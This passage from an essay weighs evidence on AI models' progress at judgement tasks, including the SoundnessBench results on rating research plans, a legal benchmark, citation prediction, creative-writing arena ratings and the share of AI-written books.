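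A model could match an individual expert well before it reached the ceiling, which is the score a perfect judge would get. If two experts' ratings are equally noisy and a perfect judge would score 85, one expert marked against the other would score only about 72. In August 2026, experts still agreed with one another more closely than models agreed with them. Todd also mentions similar progress on a second Redwood test, in which people grade models' comments on research notes about AI alignment.

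As a measure of research taste, Todd cites a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well a small model performs after extra training. A model with better taste chooses more informative experiments and reaches the same result with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. The benchmark has a major advantage over expert ratings, because the experimental results show which choices were good. But it tests only how well a model chooses experiments once somebody has set the goal. No such score exists for deciding which goals are worth pursuing, which is closer to what TASTE measures.

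The legal example comes from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5.4 could complete none of its realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Todd takes the two figures from separate leaderboards, one for version 1 of the benchmark, so a change in the test may explain part of the rise. Progress was fast but started from a very low level, and the best model still fails about five tasks in six. Todd adds that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. This shows that lawyers find the tools useful, though they may mostly use them for routine work.

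Todd quotes the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin, who called most AI output "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, Griffin said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates used to do in weeks or months. Because Griffin was a sceptic with money at stake, his change of mind is some evidence of improvement, but it is one person's account, and financial work mixes judgement with a lot of checkable arithmetic.

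*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Despite rapid progress, none of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its general index. This shows that a leading score on benchmarks is not enough for a model to replace the people who judge the work. The result is consistent with Todd's view, which accepts that models are worse at such work and disputes only that they will stay worse.

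### Can models recognise bad research plans?

Some of the least encouraging results come from asking models to judge research before it is done. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a planned experiment could answer its question. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference and kept 1,099 whose methods reviewers clearly agreed were sound or unsound. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

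Twelve models labelled these plans as sound or unsound. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 74.0% of the unsound plans on average. When told to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but they also rejected most of the sound ones.

The average of a model's success rates on the two kinds of plan measures how well it tells them apart. A model that approves every plan scores 50%.

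| Model, with the ordinary prompt | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8% | 98.4% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 70% |
| All twelve models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 59% |

With the strict prompt, the average for all twelve models was 58%, almost the same as before. The prompt made the models harsher without making them more discerning. Its effects varied a lot, with GPT-5.4 rejecting every plan and Opus 4.6 improving from 63% to 69%.

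Nearly all the models approved too often, so this looks like a shared error. It may be fairly easy to correct, because a few labelled examples could show a model where to set its threshold for approval. Training on expert ratings stopped a Qwen model from similarly overrating bad philosophical critiques. The low average is a deeper problem. Still, newer models do better than older ones from the same company on this benchmark too, so it supports Todd's claim about progress as much as the sceptics' claim about current ability.

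The labels are not perfect either. ICLR's reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have found flaws in the results that were not visible in the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same information as the models. Measured against these experts, the models approved 64.8% of the unsound plans, somewhat less than before. Only one expert judged each plan, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. But noise alone can't explain a figure as high as 64.8%. If half of the plans were sound and the experts were right only 62% of the time, a perfect judge would approve 38% of the plans they had labelled unsound.

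Predicting which papers other researchers will cite has given mixed results. A small test in 2025 took 38 papers on training language models to reason and ranked them by how quickly they had gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting this order from a short description of each paper's approach. With only 38 papers, any correlation below about 0.32 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The papers were also all on one topic and already had at least 20 citations each, so the differences between them were subtle. GPT-5.4 did much better on the pairs that Tong and colleagues built, where one paper had far more citations than the other. Models can apparently recognise large differences in papers' appeal before they can rank similar papers.

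### What do creative-writing leaderboards measure?

For creative writing, most of the evidence of progress comes from people's preferences. On Text Arena, a successor to Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings. Todd reports that the top creative-writing ratings have risen steadily, apart from a brief drop with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was a strong judge of philosophical critiques, so a model can get better at one subjective task while getting worse at another.

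These rankings have the large samples that expert benchmarks lack. With tens of thousands of votes, random noise hardly affects the order of the models, so a steady rise shows that users prefer newer models' writing. If each of ten successive models beats the previous one in 55% of votes, the last should beat the original in about 88%.

If voters slightly favour polish or flattery, ten small gains in flattery will also add up to a big lead, even if they make the writing more immediately pleasing but no better. The ratings are also only relative, so they don't measure how good the best model's writing is.

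Voters also see very little of what a model writes. Someone who reads one charming story about a lighthouse keeper can't know that the model has given thousands of other users nearly the same story. Pairwise votes on short pieces can't measure this repetition, and they give little evidence of whether a model can sustain a plot or a character for 300 pages.

Models can also be compared with human writers, though this is a separate question from whether they have improved. Todd cites a 2026 quiz in The New York Times in which readers preferred AI-written text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. Random noise would shrink a lead for the human writers towards 50% but wouldn't reverse it, so it can't easily explain a clear majority for the AI among many readers. The readers must have shared some reason for choosing the AI's text. It could be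 better written, or smooth and familiar prose could have an advantage over difficult prose in a short extract. The quiz can't distinguish between these explanations, even with more readers.

Book sales show that readers will buy books containing a lot of AI writing, but they are a weak measure of literary quality. According to Todd, about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and these books earn about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. If both figures cover the same market, these books earn less than half as much on average as other books. Many of them may also be practical guides rather than novels, and much of the appeal of a book that is a quarter AI-generated still comes from its human author. A better test of literary quality would be to ask readers who had finished whole books, without knowing who wrote them, which ones they would want to read again.
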